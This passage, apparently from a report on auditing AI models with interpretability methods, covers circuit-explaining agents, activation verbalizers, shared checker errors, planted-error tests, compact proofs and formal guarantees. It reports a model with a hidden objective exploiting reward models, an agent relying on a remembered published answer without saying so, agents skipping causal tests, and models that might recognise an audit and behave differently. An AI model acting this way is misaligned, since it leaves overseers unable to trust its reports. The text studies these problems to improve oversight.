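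Agents, which can write and run code, do more of the work themselves. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small circuits built from known programs, with 163 parts in total. The agent examined each part's activity, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal with an intervention. It then chose one of five role labels and wrote a description. The researchers also ran the agent on a ten-part circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model.

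| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Description score (maximum 1) | Llama parts described correctly | Partly correctly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Accuracy on the role labels overstates the agents' ability, since always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time. Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the small circuits but got seven of the ten Llama parts wrong, often because it mistook activity that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's results show that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to the model an auditor cares about.

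A correct answer also doesn't show that an agent tested how the circuit works. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same underlying model for both. The two agents identified what the circuit computed equally often. But Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model under study. An auditor should therefore keep the agent's code and results as well as its conclusions.

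The verbalizers that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview write descriptions without being asked a particular question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer together with a second model that rebuilds the original activity from the description. The rebuilt activity captures 60% to 80% of the variation in the original. This suggests the descriptions carry a lot of information, but the training doesn't require any particular statement to be true. When a text mentions a dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king who isn't in the text.

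The descriptions can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to AI agents investigating the model with the hidden objective, and these agents found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools. In another test, a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted the edited description back into activity, and used the difference to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time, which is decent evidence that the description reflected a real plan but poor evidence that it did so precisely.

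It is often unclear how much a reader learns from the model's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some common tests, a model that saw only the input text did as well as verbalizers or better. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for facts that Qwen3-8B could not reliably report from the text, such as an essay writer's native language. The model identified these facts more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone. An auditor of a small model might therefore learn more by having a stronger model read the transcript. The most capable models may have no stronger reader, so descriptions of internal activity could be more valuable for them.

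More training doesn't reliably make verbalizers better for auditing. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions rebuilt the activity more accurately but revealed less about the model's mathematical methods. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that under the standard training method, descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true statements throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Using these rewards for a short period at the end made checkable statements more accurate without much harm to most other measures.

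Activation oracles also don't indicate how confident an auditor should be in their answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate confidence, using models trained to keep a secret word. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. This works well for an auditor with a short list of suspicions, but it can't reveal a mechanism that isn't on the list.

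### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Using one AI system to check another's work helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI writer mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 parts, and an AI checker misses 20% of errors, whatever their cause. The checker flags 800 and leaves 200. Now suppose half of the writer's errors come from a misconception that the checker shares, so it misses all 500 of those and 20% of the others. It flags only 400 and leaves 600. The second explanation has three times as many errors left, but an auditor who looked only at the number of flags would think it was better.

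The AI system that writes an explanation and the one that checks it can both already know the published answer, which is easy to overlook. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six circuits that people had already studied, and GPT-5 to compare its explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human experts. But when the researchers asked Claude directly about the indirect object identification circuit, it listed the attention heads and their roles without running any experiments. Claude had not mentioned during its analysis that it recognized the task. GPT-5 also recalled the published circuit.

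To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent was using the experiments. Its steady accuracy before that could mean that it used memory to compensate for the shuffled results, or that it could still detect the pattern despite them.

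Published explanations can be wrong. One paper described an attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. If an AI writer and an AI checker had both learned this label from the paper, their agreement on it would add no evidence that it is correct.

One way to avoid the problem of shared knowledge is to check an explanation against the model itself. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of attention heads and measured how much the model's output changed, since heads that do the same job should be interchangeable. They scored groups from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads were more like others in their group than like those outside it. Groups chosen by experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups scored about −0.2, and the agent's groups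 averaged close to zero. This check needs neither an expert's answers nor an AI judge, but it tests only the grouping, so a good group with a false label would still pass.

### Planted errors and independent readers

Auditors can estimate what share of errors a checker catches by planting some themselves. Suppose an auditor secretly changes 50 correct labels to wrong ones, and the checker flags 40 of them, or 80%. If the checker also flags 12 real errors, the auditor can estimate that there were about 15 real errors in total and that the checker missed about three. This estimate is reasonable only if real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones.

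Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, shows how much that assumption matters. The test used the half of an autoencoder that rebuilds activity from text, and measured which of two descriptions produced activity closer to the original. The right description did better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when it was compared with a copy of itself that had one false claim added, it did better only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than guessing. A checker judged only by the first test would look perfect but might still miss the kind of error that matters in an audit. The study covers only one autoencoder and claims that could be checked against the conversation itself. Claims about a model's plans are probably harder to check.

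The rate of false alarms also matters. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained models on secret words and looked for those words in descriptions of the models' activity. For one family of models, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret word. So even if "book" appeared in every description of a model trained on it, it would be only 2.5 times as likely to appear there as in a description of one of the other models.

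Comparing the errors found by two independent readers can help estimate how many both missed. Suppose one reader finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors, so its 30 are probably about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 60. Together the readers found 50, leaving about ten. But if there were 100 errors that neither reader could detect, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be ten.

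When AI readers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a good reason for a person to check the explanation. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different AI models and sending inconsistent results for review. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true when they appeared in descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Such repetition can help people decide what to investigate, but the descriptions all come from one verbalizer and could share its errors.

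An auditor may have to choose between an accurate explainer and an independent one. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a copy of the target model was the most accurate explainer, but a copy may also share the target's blind spots. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tested a different task, recovering the content of a text, and found that a small, separate model did better than verbalizers built from the larger models under study. Using a different model may therefore reduce accuracy only a little on some tasks and a lot on others.

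AI readers can also be used to choose which graphs people see. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate 1,000 annotated graphs for how interesting they were, then used the ratings to choose ten to examine by hand. Two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name a fork of a river. Nobody knows how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting. Reading 60 of them at random and finding none interesting would still allow for up to about 47 interesting graphs. An auditor who uses an AI filter to look for dangerous behaviour should also read some of what it rejects.

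### Whether a person has to understand the whole

Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability argue that only a complete account of how a model works can rule out hidden failures or deception, so no amount of sampling can replace it. The single decisive part among 585 supports their argument, because someone reading parts at random for an hour would miss it nine times out of ten.

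Having one person read everything would not solve the problem either, because seeing more of a model's workings can make people worse at noticing its mistakes, as the apartment study showed. Engineers can make a passenger jet safe without anyone understanding every part, by dividing the work and testing how the parts fit together. But they design those parts to interact in limited ways, while training puts no such limits on the parts of a language model. Dividing an explanation among a hundred readers would therefore work only if someone also tested the interactions between their sections.

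The opposite view is that a procedure with a good record is enough, even if nobody understands the explanation it checks. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. An auditor could similarly trust a checker that catches nearly all planted errors and an explanation that predicts nearly all new experiments. This argument is strong when applied to claims that a mechanism is present and to failure rates on ordinary inputs, where the auditor can measure success directly.

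A record of catching planted errors is weaker evidence when the model might recognize the audit and behave differently, which a drug in a trial can't do. The record also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. To support a claim that something is absent, the auditor would need a reason to believe the list of possible errors is complete, and a good record can't provide one.

People can understand the checking procedure even when they can't understand the explanation. They can find out how the auditor drew the sample, what the planted errors looked like, how often the checker raised false alarms, and whether the writer and checker had learned from the same sources. Barez and colleagues say regulators should treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a human or causal check, and should repeat the evaluation when the checking system improves or a developer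 fine-tunes the model. Developers update their models often, so an auditor may have to plant new errors for each version.

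## Explanations checked by proof or calculation

Well before AI researchers did, mathematicians had to deal with explanations too long to read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer check each one. The check took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

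In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was really a proof. He thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. He argued that if the theorem counts as proved, mathematicians have begun to accept a kind of experimental evidence, because their confidence depends on a machine having worked properly.

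Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns whether people can check a proof, not whether it is a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians had always relied on experience in this way, for instance when they trusted long hand calculations. Georges Gonthier gave a more practical answer in 2005, when he finished a version of the whole proof that Coq, a general proof-checking program, could verify. Coq depends on a small core that people also use for many other proofs. A mathematician who trusts the core only has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

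Some researchers hope to check claims about AI models in the same way, so that a person reads the claim and the checker, and a machine deals with everything else.

### What a person still has to read

Suppose a developer proves that a model refuses at least 99% of dangerous requests. An auditor still has to read the specification to see exactly what the developer proved. If it defines a refusal as any answer that begins with "Sorry", the proof could be correct even if the model apologizes and then gives the dangerous instructions.

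The auditor also has to trust the checker and examine the proof's assumptions, for example that requests come from a certain distribution, or that the developer will release exactly the weights it analysed. A less obvious assumption might be that computers calculate exactly, when they actually round numbers. Even the most careful work on small transformers leaves this problem to future research.

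### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

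All the models work in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the ones it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the model gives 31 about 3.4 times as much weight as 30 and about 480 times as much as 26.

The researchers built this explanation into a verifier, a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number b. They also wrote a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design,

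E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is an input, M(t) is the model's answer, l is the correct answer, and f is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The left side is the model's average accuracy, so b is a guaranteed minimum. People only have to check the argument once, because it covers every possible set of weights. The verifier has to run again for each model, and its calculations make up nearly all of the proof. The researchers therefore measure the length of a proof in arithmetic operations.

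A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, provided the argument is correct. If the model worked differently from the explanation, the verifier would return a smaller bound b, perhaps close to zero, but never one above the model's true accuracy. Average fidelity scores don't have this protection.

The guarantee holds because the researchers assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In the earlier example of refusal A, the model would still refuse by 40 units even if all 20 unexplained units pushed towards compliance. For refusal B, the same calculation gives no guarantee, although the model does refuse. When such a calculation succeeds, it supports the absence claim that nothing in the unexplained part could have changed the answer.

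### Brute force and shorter proofs

In the simplest proof, the verifier runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without using any explanation, but it takes about 141 trillion operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each number. Suppose the model answers 50 for both 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. The averaging then ensures that it also answers 50 for 10, 30, 50, 20. So the verifier only needs to consider the largest number, the last number and one other number at a time. There are 87,360 such combinations, with a few versions of each. Position hardly matters to these models, so the verifier can also assume the worst order without weakening the guarantee much. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

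Proofs can be even shorter if they use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of a number. The verifier groups all numbers far enough below the largest and checks only the group's worst case. If another number is too close to the largest, the verifier counts the answer as wrong.

The table gives averages for the 151 models. Gross and colleagues round the last column and the number of operations to powers of two.

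| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.92% | 1.1 billion (2³⁰) |
| One other number at a time | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.3% | 16,000 (2¹⁴) |
| Smaller numbers grouped | 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% | 8,000 (2¹³) |
| Grouped, with attention simplified | 4 million (2²²) | 67.5% | 4,000 (2¹²) |
| Grouped, with attention simplified further | 2 million (2²¹) | 31.6% | 4,000 (2¹²) |

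Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values that the verifier has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force needs 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values in total. The second proof needs only five tables, such as one that lists the attention from each number to every other. These tables have 12,800 entries in total, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. The measure shows how much of the model's behaviour the verifier treats as a black box, not how much information the model contains, since the whole model has only about 8,300 weights.

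In general, proofs that use more understanding are shorter but give weaker guarantees. The third proof is about 16 times shorter than the second, and its guarantee is 25 percentage points lower. The fourth is slightly longer than the third although it leaves fewer dimensions unexplained, so more understanding doesn't always make a proof shorter.

Among proofs of the same type, a more accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee. Some proofs treat the attention head as if it followed a single pattern, and they give stronger guarantees for models where this is closer to true. In the clearest case, differences in how strongly the main pattern dominates account for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models.

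The verifier has established that the answer is right on a specific 95.3% of inputs. The proof therefore supports a claim about every input in a known class, which an attribution graph of one prompt can't do. It guarantees nothing about the other 790,000 or so inputs, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

The method works well for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained more models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers and adapted the second proof to them. The proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, and took less than two minutes even for 20 numbers. Going from 5 to 20 numbers increased the work roughly eightfold. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3.

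However, these models perform a single simple task, and the researchers write that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They only sketch the argument behind the proofs that group smaller numbers, so anyone who wanted to rely on those guarantees would have to fill in the details.

### Why small errors weaken a guarantee

The main pattern in the attention head is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so an explanation that keeps only this pattern seems almost perfect. The rest is a serious problem for a proof, even though it looks like random noise and has little effect on the model's answers.

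The model calculates attention by multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and examined how much the remainder could change the attention paid to one number compared with another. The table shows three ways to calculate this error. The last column divides each error by the average difference in attention between consecutive numbers, such as 49 and 50, to make it easier to interpret.

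| Method | Largest possible error | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look at every entry | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices and calculate a general limit | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| Calculate a limit for each matrix, then multiply the limits | 46.8 | 6.7 |

The true error is less than a third of a step, too small to make the model confuse 49 with 50. But multiplying out the matrices is the long calculation that a short proof is meant to avoid. With the third method, the proof can't rule out that the model attends more to 44 than to 50. A verifier that didn't certify inputs where another number was within 6 of the largest could guarantee at most 67% accuracy, even if the rest of the explanation were perfect.

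The worst case is so much larger because noise usually cancels out. Suppose 100 small errors each add or subtract 1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 10 in size, but a proof has to allow for 100. If each of five layers multiplied the overestimate by ten in this way, the final limit would be 100,000 times too large.

A proof could avoid this if someone could explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, because nothing in particular makes the errors cancel. If they are right, better interpretability tools won't be enough to produce short proofs about large models, and auditors will have to accept something weaker than a guarantee.

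### Using proofs to compare explanations

A compact proof can help decide between rival explanations. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues used one this way in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They studied small networks that combine two mathematical operations into one, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. Two earlier teams had published contradictory explanations of the same model on this task.

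Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. Their own broader explanation let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models they trained, in about a third of the time brute force needs. This is good evidence that the earlier explanations were missing something important, but it also shows that the benefits can be modest.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method takes account of many of the properties that make an explanation good. Their assessment is not fully independent, since Jaburi worked on the group-operations study and wrote part of one of Gross and colleagues' proofs.

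### Circuits with formal guarantees

Another group of researchers has brought proofs into the search for circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from the problem that a circuit can match a model on every image tested and stop matching when an image changes slightly. The researchers wanted circuits that satisfy

|M(z) − C(z)| ≤ δ for every z in a region,

where M(z) and C(z) are the scores that the model and the circuit give to the correct answer, δ is the largest difference allowed, and the region contains a few images and every small variation of them. To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A program called a neural network verifier then calculates whether the difference could exceed δ anywhere in the region.

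They removed parts one at a time from four small image-processing networks. In one version of the search, they left a part out if the remaining circuit still matched the model on the sample images; in the other, they did so only if the verifier could prove a match over the whole region. The table shows averages for at least 100 circuits per network. The fourth column gives the share of circuits from the sample-based search that also matched over the whole region.

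| Network's task | Parts in the network | Parts kept, sampling | Matched everywhere | Parts kept, proof | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Guiding an aircraft on a runway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

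The circuits with guarantees are only slightly larger, but they take minutes to find instead of less than a second. Most of the circuits found by sampling fail somewhere in the region. Circuits in language models may fail in the same way, since researchers usually check those on samples too.

The regions in the table are small, and larger ones can make a circuit much harder to compress. When the researchers allowed changes five times as large to the handwritten digits, the guaranteed circuits grew from 15.8 of the network's 31 parts to 28.8, which is nearly the whole model.

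Ablation scores depend on what replaces the removed parts, so the researchers also looked for circuits that match the model whatever values those parts take within a region. Circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero met this requirement 38% to 58% of the time. In the network that recognizes everyday objects, circuits guaranteed to meet it kept 65.6 of the 72 parts, so this guarantee also allowed little compression.

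A proof can sometimes show that a circuit is the smallest possible. Suppose the verifier finds that a network stops working if someone removes part A, or B and C together, or B and D together. Every working circuit must then contain A, at least one of B and C, and at least one of B and D. The smallest set that meets these conditions is A and B, so no working circuit can have fewer than two parts. If A and B also work as a circuit, that circuit is the smallest possible. The researchers applied this method to the digit network, and some of their circuits were as small as the limit allowed.

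This reasoning assumes that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Elimadi's experiments showed that this doesn't hold when circuits are judged by ordinary fidelity scores. The researchers prove that it does hold for their guarantee if the guarantee covers both changes to the input and changes to the removed parts, and if the two regions of allowed changes meet some conditions.

The largest of the four networks is the one with 72 parts, all of which are image filters in its early layers. The search left out the final layers, which contain nearly all of the network's more than 200,000 weights. The researchers acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most capable models. Applying the method to language would raise a further problem, because it isn't clear what counts as a small variation of a prompt. An image can change slightly without looking different, but changing a single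 word of a request can reverse its meaning.

### Heuristic explanations

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate what errors typically do instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has pursued this idea for several years. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), which proposes treating quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them, and then revising the estimate.

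Suppose a model has two mechanisms for recognizing dangerous requests, and each misses one request in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both mechanisms miss about one request in a million, a rate far too low to measure by testing a few hundred prompts. Suppose someone then finds that the mechanisms share a feature, so the second misses half of the requests that the first misses. The estimate rises to one in 2,000. This kind of reasoning can estimate the rate of failures that nobody has seen, but the first estimate was wrong by a factor of 500 because it left out the shared feature.

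The Center has proposed judging such explanations by surprise accounting, which adds the number of bits in the explanation to the surprise that remains once someone knows it. A lower total is better. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so correctly guessing one coin toss has a surprise of one bit.

Suppose two features read the same ten on/off switches. Each feature gives every switch a weight of +1 or −1 and becomes active when the total is above zero. An auditor notices that the two features agree on all 1,024 switch settings and wants to explain why.

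| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A list of every setting on which they agree | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| The two features have the same ten weights | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Without an explanation, the auditor has to treat each agreement as a separate coincidence, like a coin toss. Listing the agreements doesn't make them less surprising overall, because the list contains the same coincidences. The third explanation also relies on coincidences, because each pair of weights had an even chance of matching, but it needs only ten matches to account for everything else.

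Padding an explanation with irrelevant detail raises the first number, and making it vague raises the second, so neither can make the explanation look better than it is. Like the score from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, though, this measure can favour leaving out a mechanism that matters on only a few inputs.

The Center's results so far concern small models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025), compared ways to estimate how often a small transformer produces an output too rare to show up in random samples. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity worked better than ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs likely to produce the output worked better still. In 2026, the Center released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as test cases for attempts to explain a model fully. Networks this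 small are still a useful challenge, so the programme is far from explaining the models people actually use.

### Properties that nobody can specify

The main objection to this approach is that the properties auditors care about most have no formal definition. The theorem from Gross and colleagues applies to any formally specified score. The specification for their task is one line, but nobody knows how to write a specification for honesty.

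A developer could use another model to grade answers for honesty and prove that this grader would approve 99% of them. If dishonest answers that fool the grader make up 5% of all answers, the proof would guarantee only that at least 94% are honest, and the developer would need reliable evidence for the 5% figure. A model trained to satisfy the grader might also learn to exploit its mistakes, as the model with the hidden objective did with reward models.

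An auditor could instead try to prove something narrower, such as that a model refuses a certain request whatever values its test-recognition features take within a stated range. This needs no definition of honesty, and it resembles the guarantees about removed parts of a circuit. But it depends on having found and correctly labelled all the features that represent test recognition, which the proof can't establish.

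Another reply is to specify the harm instead of the model's character. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. This could work for a system that controls a power grid, because engineers can define the grid's dangerous states. For a general chatbot, someone would have to model how people react to what it says, which seems at least as hard as defining honesty.

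Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have suggested a way to avoid the definition. They would explain why a model behaves as it does on a set of trusted inputs, then flag any new output produced for different reasons. If a model refused dangerous requests in the trusted set because it recognized their content, and later refused or complied for some other reason, the method should flag the later output. It would also flag behaviour that was new but harmless, so people would have to review the flagged outputs. If the model was already being dishonest on the trusted inputs without anyone realizing, the explanation of normal behaviour would include that dishonesty, and the method would not flag it.
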